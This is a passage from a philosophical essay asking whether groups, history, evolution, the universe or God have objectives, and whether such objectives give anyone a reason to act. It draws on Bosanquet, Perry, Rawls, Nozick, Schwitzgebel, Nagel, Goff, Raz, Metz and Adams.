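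A simpler problem is that the sentences weren't equally detailed. Acme regretted "its recent decision" in one but was just "feeling regret" in the other, and the extra detail might have made the first sound more natural. Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, used pairs that differed only in the word "feeling", such as "McDonalds is upset about the court's recent ruling" and "McDonalds is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling". He found no reliable difference in how people rated them. Adding details like the court's ruling did affect ratings of sentences about groups, but not of sentences about individuals. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, later questioned the idea that people see a deep divide between thoughts and feelings.

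How natural a sentence sounds is a poor guide to what people think exists. Arico's list included "The Giants felt proud after they won the Super Bowl", which could simply mean that the players did. In Scientific American, Knobe describes later research in which people attributed exactly the same pattern of mental states to God as to Google. Believers presumably mean it literally when they say God intends something. It is much less clear that people speak literally about Google, and the ratings don't show whether they do.

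### From a bias to an error

Even if a strong bias towards seeing agents would lead people to believe in history's objectives whether or not history had any, that would not show the belief is false. People with this bias also see agents where there are some. For example, someone who suspects intentions everywhere is right that other people have them.

Probability theory shows what does follow. Let *h* be the chance that someone sees an agent when there is one, and *f* the chance that they see an agent when there isn't. Learning that they see one changes the odds that it exists as follows:

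odds afterwards = odds beforehand × *h*/*f*.

Suppose we thought there was a 20% chance of an agent, or odds of 1 to 4. If the observer is very biased, *h* might be 0.95 and *f* 0.90. The odds then rise from 0.25 to about 0.26, and the chance from 20% to about 21%. So the observer's impression is nearly worthless as evidence, but it would count against an agent only if *h* were smaller than *f*, meaning that people saw agents less often when one was there than when none was.

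A bias therefore removes only one kind of support for a claim about purpose. A manager who says that the company wants growth may be as prone to anthropomorphism as everyone else, but the budget and the bonuses still support her claim. Experiments on the bias also can't establish which purposes are real. Kelemen and her colleagues had to rely on physics and biology to decide which of their statements were unwarranted. We know that trees don't make oxygen for our benefit from biology, not from the experiment.

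### The larger person

Some people know perfectly well that they are positing a mind and think they have an argument for it. Imagine a historian who notices that an empire expanded for two hundred years under rulers with very different characters and plans. She reasons as follows:

1. For two hundred years, something was trying to expand the empire.
2. Only a person can try to do something.
3. No human being was trying to do this for two hundred years.
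4. So a larger person, the empire itself, was trying to do it.

This argument assumes, as the sceptic about history and evolution does, that only persons have objectives. The sceptic concludes that there is no objective because there is no person, whereas the historian starts from an objective and infers that a person has it. The shared premise is consistent with both conclusions, so the historian needs independent evidence that the objective exists.

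An empire could grow for two centuries without anything trying to make it grow for that long. Perhaps each ruler wanted only a safe frontier, and each conquest created a new frontier with new enemies beyond it. Even if something did have two centuries of growth as its objective, it may not have been a person, because an empire with lasting institutions could have that objective itself, as one of List and Pettit's group agents.

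People often accuse Hegel of making the state into a larger person. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1820) he calls the state an end in itself and says it has the highest right over individuals, whose highest duty is to be its members. But he also says that the state's personality becomes actual only in a human being, the monarch, so he doesn't simply picture the state as a larger person. His world spirit, which works through history, fits that description better.

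The British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet gave a more explicit argument in *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899). He says that what a person wants at one moment is rarely all that he wants. A man who wants another drink tonight also wants to be fit for work tomorrow. To find out what he really wills, we have to correct what he wants tonight by what he wants at other times. Bosanquet thinks this also requires bringing his wants into harmony with other people's. He calls the fully corrected will the man's real will, and holds that it is the same as the general will of the community. In his view the state embodies that will, so when it forces the man to do something he resists, it may only be making him do what he really wants.

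If this argument worked, it would settle whether a state's objective gives its citizens a reason to act, since the objective would already be their own. L. T. Hobhouse thought the argument was a dangerous fraud. He was reading Hegel in his garden in Highgate during the First World War when German aircraft bombed London, and he traced the raid to the doctrine in the book. He replied in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State* (1918), which he dedicated to his son, who was serving in the Royal Air Force.

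Hobhouse reduces Bosanquet's theory to three claims: we are free when we follow our real will, our real will is the general will, and the state embodies the general will. He rejects all three. What a man would want if he were wiser and more consistent may be better than what he does want, but it is an ideal, and calling it "real" doesn't make it his. People who want the same thing still have separate wills. Two walkers may both want to reach the same mountain hut, but if it has only one bed, each may want it for himself. Nor does the state embody a general will, since its laws often come out of bargains that nobody much likes.

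The criticism of Bosanquet doesn't depend on blaming Hegel for an air raid, which is implausible because the pilots need not have read him. Bosanquet is right that people correct their present wants in the light of their other wants, and that this is part of what makes them persons. His mistake is to extend this correction to the wants of their neighbours. A man's wants can be perfectly consistent from one year to the next and still include a motorway that would ruin the village.

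### An alphabet is not a letter

In *Is There a Social Mind?* (1922), the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry attacked a more general assumption behind such theories, that a whole made of minds must itself be a mind. Nobody calls an alphabet a collective letter or an army a collective soldier. Fourteen people in a lift may together weigh a ton, but the unity of a ton has nothing in common with the unity of a person. Perry adds that these examples don't settle the question, because some organisms do consist of smaller organisms.

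Perry also denies that a larger whole must be a higher one. The zoologist W. M. Wheeler had compared an ant colony to a gigantic single-celled creature, with the nest as its shell, the queen as its nucleus and the files of workers as the extensions it uses to feel its way about. Perry points out that this would make the colony a much more primitive animal than an ant. He thinks nations are similar. People who find the life of America richer than any American's are counting everything that Americans do, such as studying Einstein. America itself doesn't do most of these things, though it does own forests and claim cable rights.

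This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we should serve a society because it is a greater being than we are. Perry is less convincing when he claims that groups can't reason or act purposively. He says you can't divide a syllogism among three men by giving each one line to think. But a court does something close to this when it derives its verdict from its votes on the conditions for liability. Perry might answer that somebody has to draw the conclusion in his own head. That is true, but the reasoning still begins from the court's findings, not from that person's beliefs.

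His argument about purpose has a similar weakness. He thinks the connections between an end and the means to it lie within a single nervous system, though he admits he can't make his reasons fully clear. In the pension fund, those connections depend on a deed and quarterly figures as well as on seven trustees, who can look up the rule in the deed if they forget it.

Perry thinks it is harmless to call a college one's alma mater if the college deserves the devotion, and useful to treat a corporation as a person in law. The danger of personification, he thinks, is that people will stay loyal to something that no longer deserves their loyalty, or waste their efforts because they believe it has powers it lacks.

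### One person's loss and another's gain

The idea that a society is a larger person can also affect an ethical argument when nobody believes it. Utilitarians hold that we should produce as much total wellbeing as possible. John Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that they take a principle suited to one person's choices and apply it to a whole society.

Consider someone deciding whether to go to the dentist. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on measure how well her life goes at different times, it makes sense for her to choose whatever makes

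*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + …

as large as possible, and to accept a bad morning for the sake of years without toothache. A utilitarian uses the same sum for society, except that the numbers now stand for different people. Suppose a policy costs Ann 5 and gives Ben 6. The total rises by 1, as it does for the dentist's patient if she loses 5 today and gains 6 next year. But the patient gets the 6, while Ann gets nothing. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

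A utilitarian can reply that gains and losses can be added up without belonging to one person, just as an engineer can add the weights of Perry's fourteen passengers without assuming that any one passenger has the total weight. The utilitarian can say that Ben's gain matters exactly as much as a gain of the same size to Ann, and that it happens to be slightly larger than Ann's loss. The reply seems right, so utilitarians needn't believe in a larger person. But then they can't justify the policy by comparing it with a visit to the dentist. The patient accepts the pain because she herself will be better off, so utilitarians have to give Ann some other reason to accept her loss.

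Robert Nozick also uses the example of going to the dentist in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), when arguing against the view that some people must make sacrifices for the overall social good. He replies that "there is no social entity with a good that undergoes some sacrifice". There are only different people with their own lives, so using one of them for the sake of others benefits only those others.

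Nozick denies that society has a good of its own, which is different from denying that it has objectives. His denial also doesn't rule out every defence of taxing one person to help another. We can defend taxing Ann to pay for Ben's operation by saying that Ben will die without it, and this defence doesn't mention a social entity. Nozick has further objections to such taxes.

### The United States as a conscious being

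Eric Schwitzgebel has an argument that casts doubt on Nozick's denial, which few people would question. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), he addresses materialists, who believe that everything is ultimately physical. Most of them think that a rabbit is conscious because of how its parts are organised, how they exchange information and how the animal responds to the world. They also tend to agree that consciousness doesn't require a brain exactly like ours.

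Schwitzgebel tests this with imaginary aliens. One species resembles squid, with parts of their brains in detachable limbs that communicate by light signals. Another looks like woolly mammoths, but their heads contain millions of insects instead of neurons. Both behave as intelligently as we do. Schwitzgebel thinks that if we met them, it would be mere prejudice to deny them consciousness because they were spread out or had insects for parts.

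But then it is hard to say what the United States lacks. Its parts are people, who exchange enormous amounts of information. It defends its borders, watches for asteroids, regulates its trade, responds to threats from other countries and keeps records about itself. Schwitzgebel concludes that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Some theorists try to avoid this conclusion by holding that no conscious thing can have conscious parts. Schwitzgebel replies with a case adapted from the philosopher Ned Block. Suppose tiny conscious creatures gradually replaced the particles in your brain and kept it working exactly as before. It would be strange if you stopped being conscious just because your brain now had conscious parts.

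That seems a good reply, but the aliens differ from the United States in a more important way. We can talk with one of the mammoths. It has a single point of view, and we can't explain its conversation by anything simpler than a mind, since none of the insects in its head can talk. When the United States makes a statement, a person has written it, and that person's mind already explains why it makes sense. A materialist can therefore accept that the mammoths have minds and ask for more evidence that the country does, although she should admit she can't say exactly how much more.

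The idea that the United States is conscious can't be dismissed just because it seems absurd. Schwitzgebel (2013) argues in *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* that any fully worked-out theory of the mind will contradict common sense somewhere. He isn't committed to a conscious United States, since a reader who can't accept it may take the argument for it as a reason to doubt materialism. If the country were conscious, Nozick would have a problem, because things might then go well or badly for it. But we still wouldn't know what it was trying to do, if anything, since a person can be conscious without trying to do anything.

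### Purposes that belong to nobody

Thomas Nagel avoids the need for a larger person by suggesting that nature may have ends that nobody has. Nagel is an atheist, but in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) he doubts that physics and natural selection, as we now understand them, can explain why the universe contains consciousness, reason and value. He proposes that some laws of nature may be teleological, meaning they make an event more likely because of what it leads to. The ordinary laws of physics would have to leave more than one future open, and the teleological laws would favour the futures that lead towards life and mind. Nagel says he isn't confident that this makes sense, but he doesn't see why it shouldn't.

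A simple example makes the proposal clearer and shows why it is hard to test. Suppose a young planet can develop in two ways, A and B, and the ordinary laws give each a chance of one half. Life will arise with probability 0.2 after A and 0.1 after B. If there are only ordinary laws, life arises on

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15,

or 15%, of such planets. Now imagine a teleological law that makes life certain, by weighting every step according to how likely it was to lead to life. A was twice as likely to do so as B, so the law sends two planets in three down path A.

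The creatures on one of these planets can't tell from their own past whether anything was steering it. Learning that their planet had followed path A wouldn't show that the law exists, because even without the law, two thirds of the planets on which life arose by luck followed path A (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is two thirds of 0.15). They would need to count how many other planets are lifeless. This law is extreme, and a weaker one would leave some traces in the past, but counting planets would still be the better test.

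Nagel argues instead that consciousness and reason are too remarkable to be accidents. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober objects in his review *Remarkable Facts* (2012) that something can be remarkable and improbable without there being a law that makes it likely. Any person's existence depends on thousands of earlier couples having met, and most of them could easily have missed each other. Each meeting has an ordinary explanation, and nobody thinks a law of nature made that person's birth likely.

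Even if there were teleological laws, they would be very unusual tendencies, not objectives as defined here. Nothing in them represents life or could recognise that it had made a mistake. Nagel could reject the definition and say that life is nature's end because the laws favour it. But a law could also favour crystals, which would make crystals nature's end in the same sense. Nagel thinks that value comes with life and consciousness, which distinguishes them from crystals, but they would have that value even if they had arisen by luck.

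Philip Goff defends a cosmic purpose on other grounds in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), one being that several constants of physics seem to lie in the narrow range that allows life. For example, when hydrogen fuses into helium, about 0.007 of its mass becomes energy. If the force responsible had been a little weaker and the figure were 0.006, the universe would have contained almost nothing but hydrogen, and if the figure were 0.008, hardly any hydrogen would have survived the beginning of the universe. Goff argues that we should expect such values if the universe has a purpose that involves life, and should be astonished by them if they are due to chance.

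One objection is that we infer the purpose from the result. The universe contains far more empty space than life, so somebody could just as well say that it exists to produce empty space. As with Dennett's lectern, we can always choose a goal that fits. Goff can answer that life is a less arbitrary choice because it is valuable and empty space isn't, but then he has to assume that a cosmic purpose would be a good one. The amount of suffering in the world makes that assumption less obvious, and it is also Goff's reason for rejecting an all-powerful and perfectly good God.

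Another objection is that there may be vast numbers of universes with different constants, and that we naturally find ourselves in one that allows life. Goff thinks this repeats a gambler's mistake. Someone who walks into a casino and sees a double six shouldn't infer that people have been rolling dice there all evening, because earlier rolls wouldn't make this one more likely to be a double six. Defenders of many universes reply that we are more like someone the casino wakes only when a double six comes up. For her, being awake is some evidence that there have been many rolls. Philosophers still disagree about which comparison is right, so the constants are uncertain evidence of a purpose.

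Goff considers laws like Nagel's as one way the universe could have a purpose. Another is that the universe itself is a conscious mind, which acts for the good within limits. This would give the purpose an owner again, by treating the whole universe as a super-person. Goff does this openly, as one explanation among others. But if the universe made all its choices at the beginning, we can't watch it meet an obstacle and try something else, which is how we came to credit the cat with an objective.

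### A person or a pattern

It is easier to test whether a society has an objective than whether the universe does, because we can put new obstacles in a society's way. Suppose a town has approved almost no new houses for thirty years, and a builder complains that the town is trying to keep outsiders out. His sister thinks the pattern arises only because people object to building next to their own homes, and every site so far has been next to somebody's.

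They could find out by proposing houses in an old quarry that nobody can see or hear. If the objections stop, the sister was right. If the council refuses permission and finds a new excuse each time the builder meets its conditions, his view looks more plausible. It looks more plausible still if the next council does the same, although none of its members live near the quarry or cared about newcomers before they were elected. The builder should make his prediction before he applies, so that he can't fit it to the decision. He should also look for whatever passes the aim from one council to the next, such as a policy in the files or the advice that officials give to new members.

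All this would show only that the council, as a group agent, has an objective. To show that it is a person, the builder would have to argue with it. He might point out that the school will close without new families, and see whether the council can weigh that against its policy, explain its decision, and make a promise that later councillors keep even though they dislike it. Some councils could pass this test. Passing would not show that the council feels anything. Nor would it be evidence that the town is a larger person, unless the town did something that neither the council nor the residents could explain.

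## How someone else's objective can give you a reason

Suppose the quarry test supports the builder, and the town council really is trying to keep newcomers out. A clerk who has just joined its planning office can accept this and still ask why she should help. The revolutionary's comrade could ask the same thing if history turned out to have an objective. But people often do have reasons to further other people's objectives, and they can come to have them in at least six ways.

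### Six ways it can happen

If your neighbour is campaigning to keep the local library open and you want it to stay open too, you have a reason to help her. But you had a reason to save the library before you met her, and you will still have it if she moves away. Her campaign mainly changes which steps are worth taking, since two people can run a stall that one can't. Something without a mind can help in the same way. A farmer who wants silt on his low field can open a gate when the river floods, even though the river has no aim.

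Suppose you think the library is a waste of money, but you promised your neighbour you would deliver her leaflets on Saturday. Your promise gives you a reason to deliver them that someone with the same opinions who made no promise doesn't have. Accepting a role can have the same effect, as it does for the ship's doctor with a seasick passenger. Your neighbour must be able to accept your promise and release you from it, which a well-organised company can also do. A mountaineer may vow to a mountain that he will return, but the mountain can't release him if he breaks his leg. If he owes it to anyone to go back, he owes it to himself or to the people who heard him. A promise to do something wicked gives you no more reason to do it than the protection racket's treasurer gets from his role.

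A person with authority can give reasons to people who have promised nothing. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following her directives than by deciding for yourself what to do. For example, suppose a cargo ship's captain reaches the mouth of an unfamiliar river, and a local pilot tells him which of two channels to use. The captain already has a strong reason to keep his ship off the sandbanks, and he is more likely to succeed if he does as she says.

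Raz adds that her directive should replace the captain's own weighing of depths and currents, so he shouldn't treat it as just one more thing to weigh. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the pilot picks the right channel 90% of the time and the captain 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They then disagree on

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34,

or 34% of occasions, and the pilot is right on 27 of every 34. If the captain always follows her, he is right 90% of the time. If he overrules her in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, he is right only

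0.9 × 0.7 + 0.34/2 = 0.80,

or 80% of the time. He would do better to overrule her only if he could tell which of his objections were good ones.

The pilot's directives bind the captain because they help him do what he already has reason to do. Her wish to be home in time for supper does not give him a reason to hurry. Raz also excludes matters on which it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide correctly. Even if the aunt could judge better than the couple whether they would enjoy being parents, she would have no authority over whether they have a child.

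An authority must also be able to issue directives. Raz holds that a directive can bind people only if somebody at least presents it as a view of how they should behave. A barometer helps the captain too, but it only shows him the air pressure, and he has to decide what to do about it. A satnav is harder to classify, since it gives instructions and many drivers do better by following them. But the instructions lead to a destination that the driver typed in.

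Sometimes you have a reason to help because success would be good for the one who is trying. If a wet dog is scratching at the back door, you have a reason to let it in, because it is cold. If the dog tries to eat a bar of chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs, you have a reason to stop it. In both cases your reason depends on the dog's welfare, and its objective is at most a clue to that. We have a reason to keep a patient in a deep coma warm, even though she isn't trying to do anything. The one you help doesn't have to be a person, but it does have to be something that can fare well or badly. Bedau pointed out that a whirlpool has no interests, so nobody has a reason of this kind to keep one going.

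With people, the objective itself seems to count for more. If a stranger is struggling to get a pram up the steps of a railway station, most of us would help her lift it without first asking whether catching the train would be good for her. Kant held that to treat people as ends in themselves, we must make their ends our own as far as possible. This comes close to saying that a person's objective gives you a reason just because she has it. But Kant does not ask us to adopt people's immoral ends, and we should not help the stranger if she has just stolen the pram with the baby in it. His view also relies on the special standing of rational beings.

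What others pursue can also be evidence of what is worth pursuing. Suppose a woman who has gathered mushrooms in the same forest for fifty years sets off up the north slope, and you decide to go that way too. Her choice is good evidence because she would be much less likely to climb the slope if there were nothing there. Once you have reached the top and looked around, her plans give you no further reason to search. Even a process with no mind can supply evidence. A stream can show a lost walker the way down, since water tends to reach the valley, where there are houses, but experienced hillwalkers warn against following one because streams go over waterfalls. Unlike the mushroom picker, who is looking for what you are looking for, a stream takes a course that doesn't depend on what is good for walkers.

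Finally, the other party may reward or punish you. If a mugger with a knife wants your wallet, you have a strong reason to hand it over. That reason may disappear if a police officer arrives, even though the mugger still wants the wallet. To make a threat or an offer, the other party must be able to notice what you do and respond to it. A tide can't do that, though it can make rowing against it tiring. This gives the rower a reason to wait until the tide turns, but not a reason to help it come in.

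| How the objective comes to matter | What else must be true | Could a process with no mind qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| You share it | You already have a reason to want the same thing | Yes, if it happens to move things that way |
| You made a promise or took on a role | The commitment is one you ought to keep | No, but the people you made it to could |
| Its bearer has authority | You act better on your own reasons by following directives | Only if it issues directives |
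| Success would be good for its bearer | The bearer has interests, or ends that deserve respect | Only if something can be good for it |
| It is evidence of what is worthwhile | The bearer tends to pursue worthwhile things | Yes, if its course depends on what matters to you |
| Its bearer will reward or punish you | The reward or penalty is real and depends on what you do | No, though resisting it may be costly |

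### The missing premise

In every one of these cases, we can leave the objective as it is and remove the reason by changing something else. You might never have made the promise, or the mushroom picker might be hopelessly lost. So the following argument is incomplete, whatever X is:

1. X aims at O.
2. So you have a reason to promote O.

The inference from "X has objective O" to "you have a reason to promote O" needs another premise about you, X or O, and whether you have a reason depends on that premise. A comrade who is told only that history has an objective still lacks that premise.

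Someone might reply that every objective gives everybody a small reason, which other reasons usually outweigh. On this view, the householder has a slight reason to let the burglar take her silver. But even an outweighed reason usually calls for some explanation or amends. If you miss lunch with a friend because you had to take a child to hospital, you owe him an explanation and will probably want to make it up to him. The householder who locks her window owes the burglar nothing. Perhaps her reason to help him is too small to create any such debt, but hardly anyone would be persuaded to join a revolution by a reason that small.

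A critic could also object that the test is too strict, because no fact gives anyone a reason to act without a principle connecting that fact to the action. "That child is drowning" gives you a reason to jump in only if drowning children ought to be rescued. This is true, but you don't need to know anything more about the child to have a reason to help her. If you know only that *something* has an objective, you still need to know who or what has it, what it is, and what you have to do with it.

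### Being made for a purpose

Believers in God often hold that there is one objective everybody has a reason to serve, because God made us for it. Philosophers usually discuss this idea as a theory of what makes life meaningful. This is closely related to the question of reasons, since many philosophers think meaning gives people a basic reason to act.

The philosopher Kurt Baier attacked the idea in his 1957 lecture *The Meaning of Life*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* places the lecture at the start of a large body of philosophical writing on the subject. Baier distinguishes the purpose a woman has when she crosses the road to post a letter from the purpose a tool has because somebody made it for something. It would be an insult to ask a man in livery at a garden party what his purpose is in the second sense. Baier thinks that a God who made us for a purpose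 would insult us in the same way, by treating us like gadgets or domestic animals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) suggests two things that might follow if Baier were right. Perhaps a morally perfect God would never assign us a purpose, or perhaps we could get no meaning from fulfilling one that God assigned. It also lists several reasons the assignment might be degrading. God might threaten to punish us, expect us to defer to a superior's aims, or offend our dignity just by creating us with an end in mind.

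In *How God could assign us a purpose without disrespect* (2013), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz says that most writers on the subject reject Baier's argument, including many who, like him, don't think that meaning depends on God. An everyday example shows why. Two bakers may have a daughter partly because they hope she will one day run the bakery. They degrade her if they raise her only for that, or throw her out when she chooses to study law. But if they love her, teach her to bake and leave the choice to her, she seems to have nothing to complain about.

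But the daughter's freedom to refuse also shows that her parents' purpose does little to settle what she should do. She may have reasons to take over the bakery, such as her love of the work or a promise she made to her father. If she has no such reasons, learning that her parents had the bakery in mind when they conceived her doesn't give her one.

Even some believers distinguish asking what purpose anyone had in making humans from asking what would give human lives meaning. Swinburne (2016), who believes in life after death, draws this distinction in *The Meaning of Life*.

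Metz (2019) observes in *God, Soul and the Meaning of Life* that if the human race as a whole had a point, it would not follow that any particular person's life did. Many Christians and Muslims think God assigned everybody the same purpose, while one strain of Jewish thought holds that some commandments apply only to the Jewish people, and some philosophers think God would need a different purpose for each individual. So someone who wants to act on God's purpose must find out whether it includes her, just as the comrade must find out why history's demand applies to him.

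### Cutlets and leaky taps

In *The Absurd*, Thomas Nagel (1971) imagines we discover that other creatures bred the human race for food. These breeders have an objective, and they created us to serve it. Nagel gives two reasons why this would not make our lives meaningful. First, we would still know nothing about the significance of the breeders' own lives. Second, though our role as food might make our lives meaningful to the breeders, it is not clear how it would make our lives meaningful to us.

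In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick removes the first of these doubts. He imagines that humans exist to provide food that passing intergalactic travellers need, and stipulates that the travellers are important. Their importance hardly makes that purpose more welcome. Nozick also asks whether we would be satisfied with a trivial part in God's plan, equivalent to fixing a mildly annoying leaky tap. Whether serving an enterprise is meaningful therefore depends on what we do for it as well as on how important it is.

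If the travellers would otherwise starve, their hunger may still give us some reason to let them eat us, since any creature's hunger counts for something, though we would have strong reasons of our own to offer them other food. The fact that someone made us to be their food adds nothing to that reason, which would be just as strong if they had landed here by accident and found humans whom nobody had made for any purpose.

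Nagel admits that people who serve a revolution or the glory of God are in a different position. They can come to feel that the larger thing is part of them, whereas a chicken does not share in the glory of coq au vin. But he argues that anyone who can step back from her own life and doubt its point can do the same with the progress of history or science.

Nagel still allows that a large cause can give someone a reason to act. He thinks that justification has to stop somewhere, and that it may legitimately stop at a large cause. It can also stop much sooner. Nobody needs a larger purpose to have a reason to take aspirin for a headache, or to keep a child's hand away from a hot stove. His argument undermines the hope that a big enough purpose will be immune to doubt. If the clerk in the planning office doubts that her work is worth doing, learning that the council is part of a plan for the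 whole region won't help unless the plan is worth carrying out.

Nozick explored a reason for disagreeing, which is that perhaps whatever is limited can get its meaning only from something beyond it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a woman's life might have meaning because of her husband, who might be important because of his work, which must in turn be important because of something else. The series could end only in something unlimited, with nothing beyond it, which we might call God.

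The argument's weak point is its assumption that meaning must always come from something else that has meaning. Metz notes that we can sensibly ask about a thing's wider point without implying that it would be pointless without one. Nozick himself later suggested that a thing could get its meaning from something that was simply valuable, such as something beautiful. Even if the argument worked, it would support an unlimited source of meaning without showing that this source had an objective. Many of the argument's defenders think the source is beyond description, so they can hardly describe it as trying to do anything.

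### Commands and goodness

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question applies to God's commands, and to the objectives of anything else we are supposed to serve. If God wants people to be kind because kindness is good, then we already had a reason to be kind, and God's wanting it can at most inform us of that reason or add to it. If kindness is good only because God wants it, then cruelty would have been good if God had wanted that instead, and God had no reason to prefer kindness to cruelty.

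This is a serious problem for what Metz calls purpose theory. *Defending the Purpose Theory of Meaning in Life* (Poettcker 2015) defends a strict form of the theory, on which a life is meaningful exactly to the extent that it fulfils a purpose God has assigned. The standard objection, as Metz sets it out, is that some purposes, such as giving money to the poor, seem to make a life meaningful, while others, such as feeding travellers with our own flesh, don't. The content of the purpose must then be what matters, rather than its source.

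Purpose theorists have a good reply, which is that a perfectly good God couldn't have assigned us a purpose like the breeders'. They add that goodness itself depends on God. William Lane Craig, for example, holds that God forbids rape because it is bad, and that it is bad because it is incompatible with God's nature. If he is right, badness depends on God but doesn't result from an arbitrary decision. This position avoids both unattractive answers to Socrates' question.

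Metz doubts that we need God to explain such values, and compares them with health. Health seems good for its own sake. Its value doesn't depend only on what we enjoy or want, since it would be unwise to give up one's mental health for a long and pleasant mania. Yet biologists and psychologists can explain what makes people healthy without mentioning God. If nature can contain one objective good, it may contain others, including the kindness, knowledge and creativity that make lives meaningful. Metz doesn't claim this settles the dispute, which depends on difficult questions about what values are and how we know them.

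However that question is settled, purpose theorists have conceded that God's purpose counts because God is perfectly good, not simply because God has it. They also use God's goodness to explain why the breeders' purpose doesn't count. A believer who claims that God wants something can therefore complete the argument by adding the premise that God is perfectly good. Someone who makes the same claim about a river or an economy would have to show that it, too, is perfectly good, or at least a very good judge.

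Robert Adams gives the most persuasive account of why it might matter that God has actually asked for something. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), he argues that things are good insofar as they resemble God, but that we are obligated to do only what a loving God commands. A command can therefore turn a good but optional act into an obligation. For example, it would be good of you to visit a friend's mother in hospital, but you don't have to. If the friend once sat with your own mother for a week and now asks you to go, you may owe it to him, because his request gives you a new reason.

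Adams thinks the strength of such a reason depends on the relationship, on the character of whoever makes the demand, and on the value of what they demand. A creator who loves us and has given us everything we enjoy would rate very highly on the first two. Adams also accepts that the reason has limits, and in an earlier paper he says it would not be wrong to disobey God if God commanded cruelty for its own sake.

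Gratitude is a real reason to act, and it can apply to people who never promised anything. If parents worked nights to put their daughter through medical school, she has a reason to help them when they are old. She doesn't therefore have to marry the man they like, because gratitude usually calls for some return but doesn't entitle the giver to choose its form. A believer can reply that the debt to God is incomparably larger, and that a loving God would ask only for what is good for us anyway. That may be so, but then much of the reason to do what God asks comes from God's love and the value of what is asked, not from gratitude.

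Whether we owe gratitude also depends on the giver's motive. Nagel's breeders created us, but we owe them no thanks because they raised us for food. We owe the rain no thanks for watering our crops either, because it doesn't fall for anyone's sake. So Adams's argument works for a God who loves us, but not for a process that produced us unintentionally.

Some believers claim more modestly that life can be meaningful without God but would be far more meaningful with one. This is a sensible retreat, since the lives of Einstein and Mandela seem meaningful whether or not God exists. They say that if God exists, by doing good we also please a perfect person and play a part in something of cosmic significance. Metz replies that if pleasing God can greatly increase the meaning of a life, displeasing God can presumably reduce it just as much, so it isn't clear that we would gain on balance. Even if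 we did, pleasing God would matter because of what God is like, and pleasing Nagel's breeders would add nothing to anyone's life.

Metz has another objection to purpose theory. He thinks the best reason for basing life's meaning on God is that God is infinite and has perfections that nothing in nature has. On the traditional view, these include being outside time and never changing. But trying to bring something about normally requires doing one thing before another and waiting for the result. If God is outside time, believers may have to say that God has a purpose only in a sense distantly like ours.

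### What changes with the theory of reasons

So far we have relied on ordinary judgements about prams and promises. Philosophers who disagree about where reasons come from will explain these judgements differently, and in some cases reject them.

If Williams is right that reasons must connect with what a person already cares about, each of the six cases needs one more condition. A promise gives you a reason only if you care about something that supports keeping it, such as your good name or your neighbour. A man has no reason to take the other end of the woman's pram if he would still care nothing about her after full and accurate reflection. God's commands would give reasons only to people whose love, fear, gratitude or concern for others could lead them to obey. The view also makes it easier for an objective to give someone a reason, because a woman who has devoted her life to the revolution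 has a reason to serve it even if the cause is not worth much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar disagreement about what makes a life meaningful. Subjectivists hold that a life is meaningful if the person achieves what she cares about most, so serving a cause can make her life meaningful whether or not anybody assigned it to her. Their critics reply that someone might care above all about keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. Most people would think he had wasted his life even if he succeeded, which suggests that the cause must also be worth something.

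Parfit and Scanlon would accept most of the ordinary judgements as they stand. On their view, the woman with the pram needs help, which gives any passer-by a reason to help her, whether or not he cares. Nor can the revolutionary's devotion turn a bad cause into a good one. An objective matters only when it belongs to a larger set of facts that make something worth doing, such as the fact that a person has reasonably set her heart on it.

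Stout's thesis suggests an even stronger reason to doubt that someone's objective is enough to give another person a reason to act. Suppose Boris returns a jacket because he can't afford it. Stout argues that the basic explanation is the fact that he can't afford it, which also justifies what he does. This differs from the usual view that his real reasons are mental states, such as his belief that the jacket is too expensive and his desire to save money. If Stout is right, even Boris's own reason to return the jacket is the state of his bank account, not his aim of getting a refund. It would be odd if that aim nevertheless gave the woman behind him in the queue a reason to help him get one.

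Mulgan, in *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?*, asks whether the universe could have a purpose that does not centre on humans. Suppose we became certain that Goff was right about cosmic purpose, and that everything was leading to a civilisation of marvellous beings in another galaxy. Suppose too that we could help them by sending a signal, at some expense. On Williams's view, whether you had a reason to send it would depend on whether you could come to care about them by reflecting on what you already care about. On Parfit's view, you would have a reason if their lives would be worth living and the signal would help, and you would have the same reason if they were going to arise by luck instead. On Adams's view, you might also be obliged to send it, but only if whoever had the purpose loved us and had asked us to.

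## Evolution: what it can be said to aim at, and whether that binds anyone

When the aunt says that evolution wants the couple to reproduce, she may mean that natural selection is trying to get them to have children. Or she may mean that it has shaped human beings to want children above all, so the couple must want them too, whatever they say. Either claim could be true without the other, since a carpenter can try to make a chair that has no aims of its own, and trout can try to catch flies in a river that isn't trying to do anything.

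### Organisms and the process that shaped them

At the end of each day, a few workers of the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* seal the entrance to their nest from the outside. This hides the nest, but those workers die in the cold before morning. Birch (2019) observes in *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha* that it is very hard to describe these ants without saying that they seal the nest to protect their sisters.

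Philosophers call such descriptions agential thinking. In the 2018 book that Birch reviewed, Okasha distinguishes two kinds. A biologist may treat an evolved organism as an agent, by saying that an ant wants to save its sisters, or treat natural selection itself as one, by saying that Mother Nature chose ants that were willing to die. Okasha thinks the first kind is often useful and the second is usually misleading.

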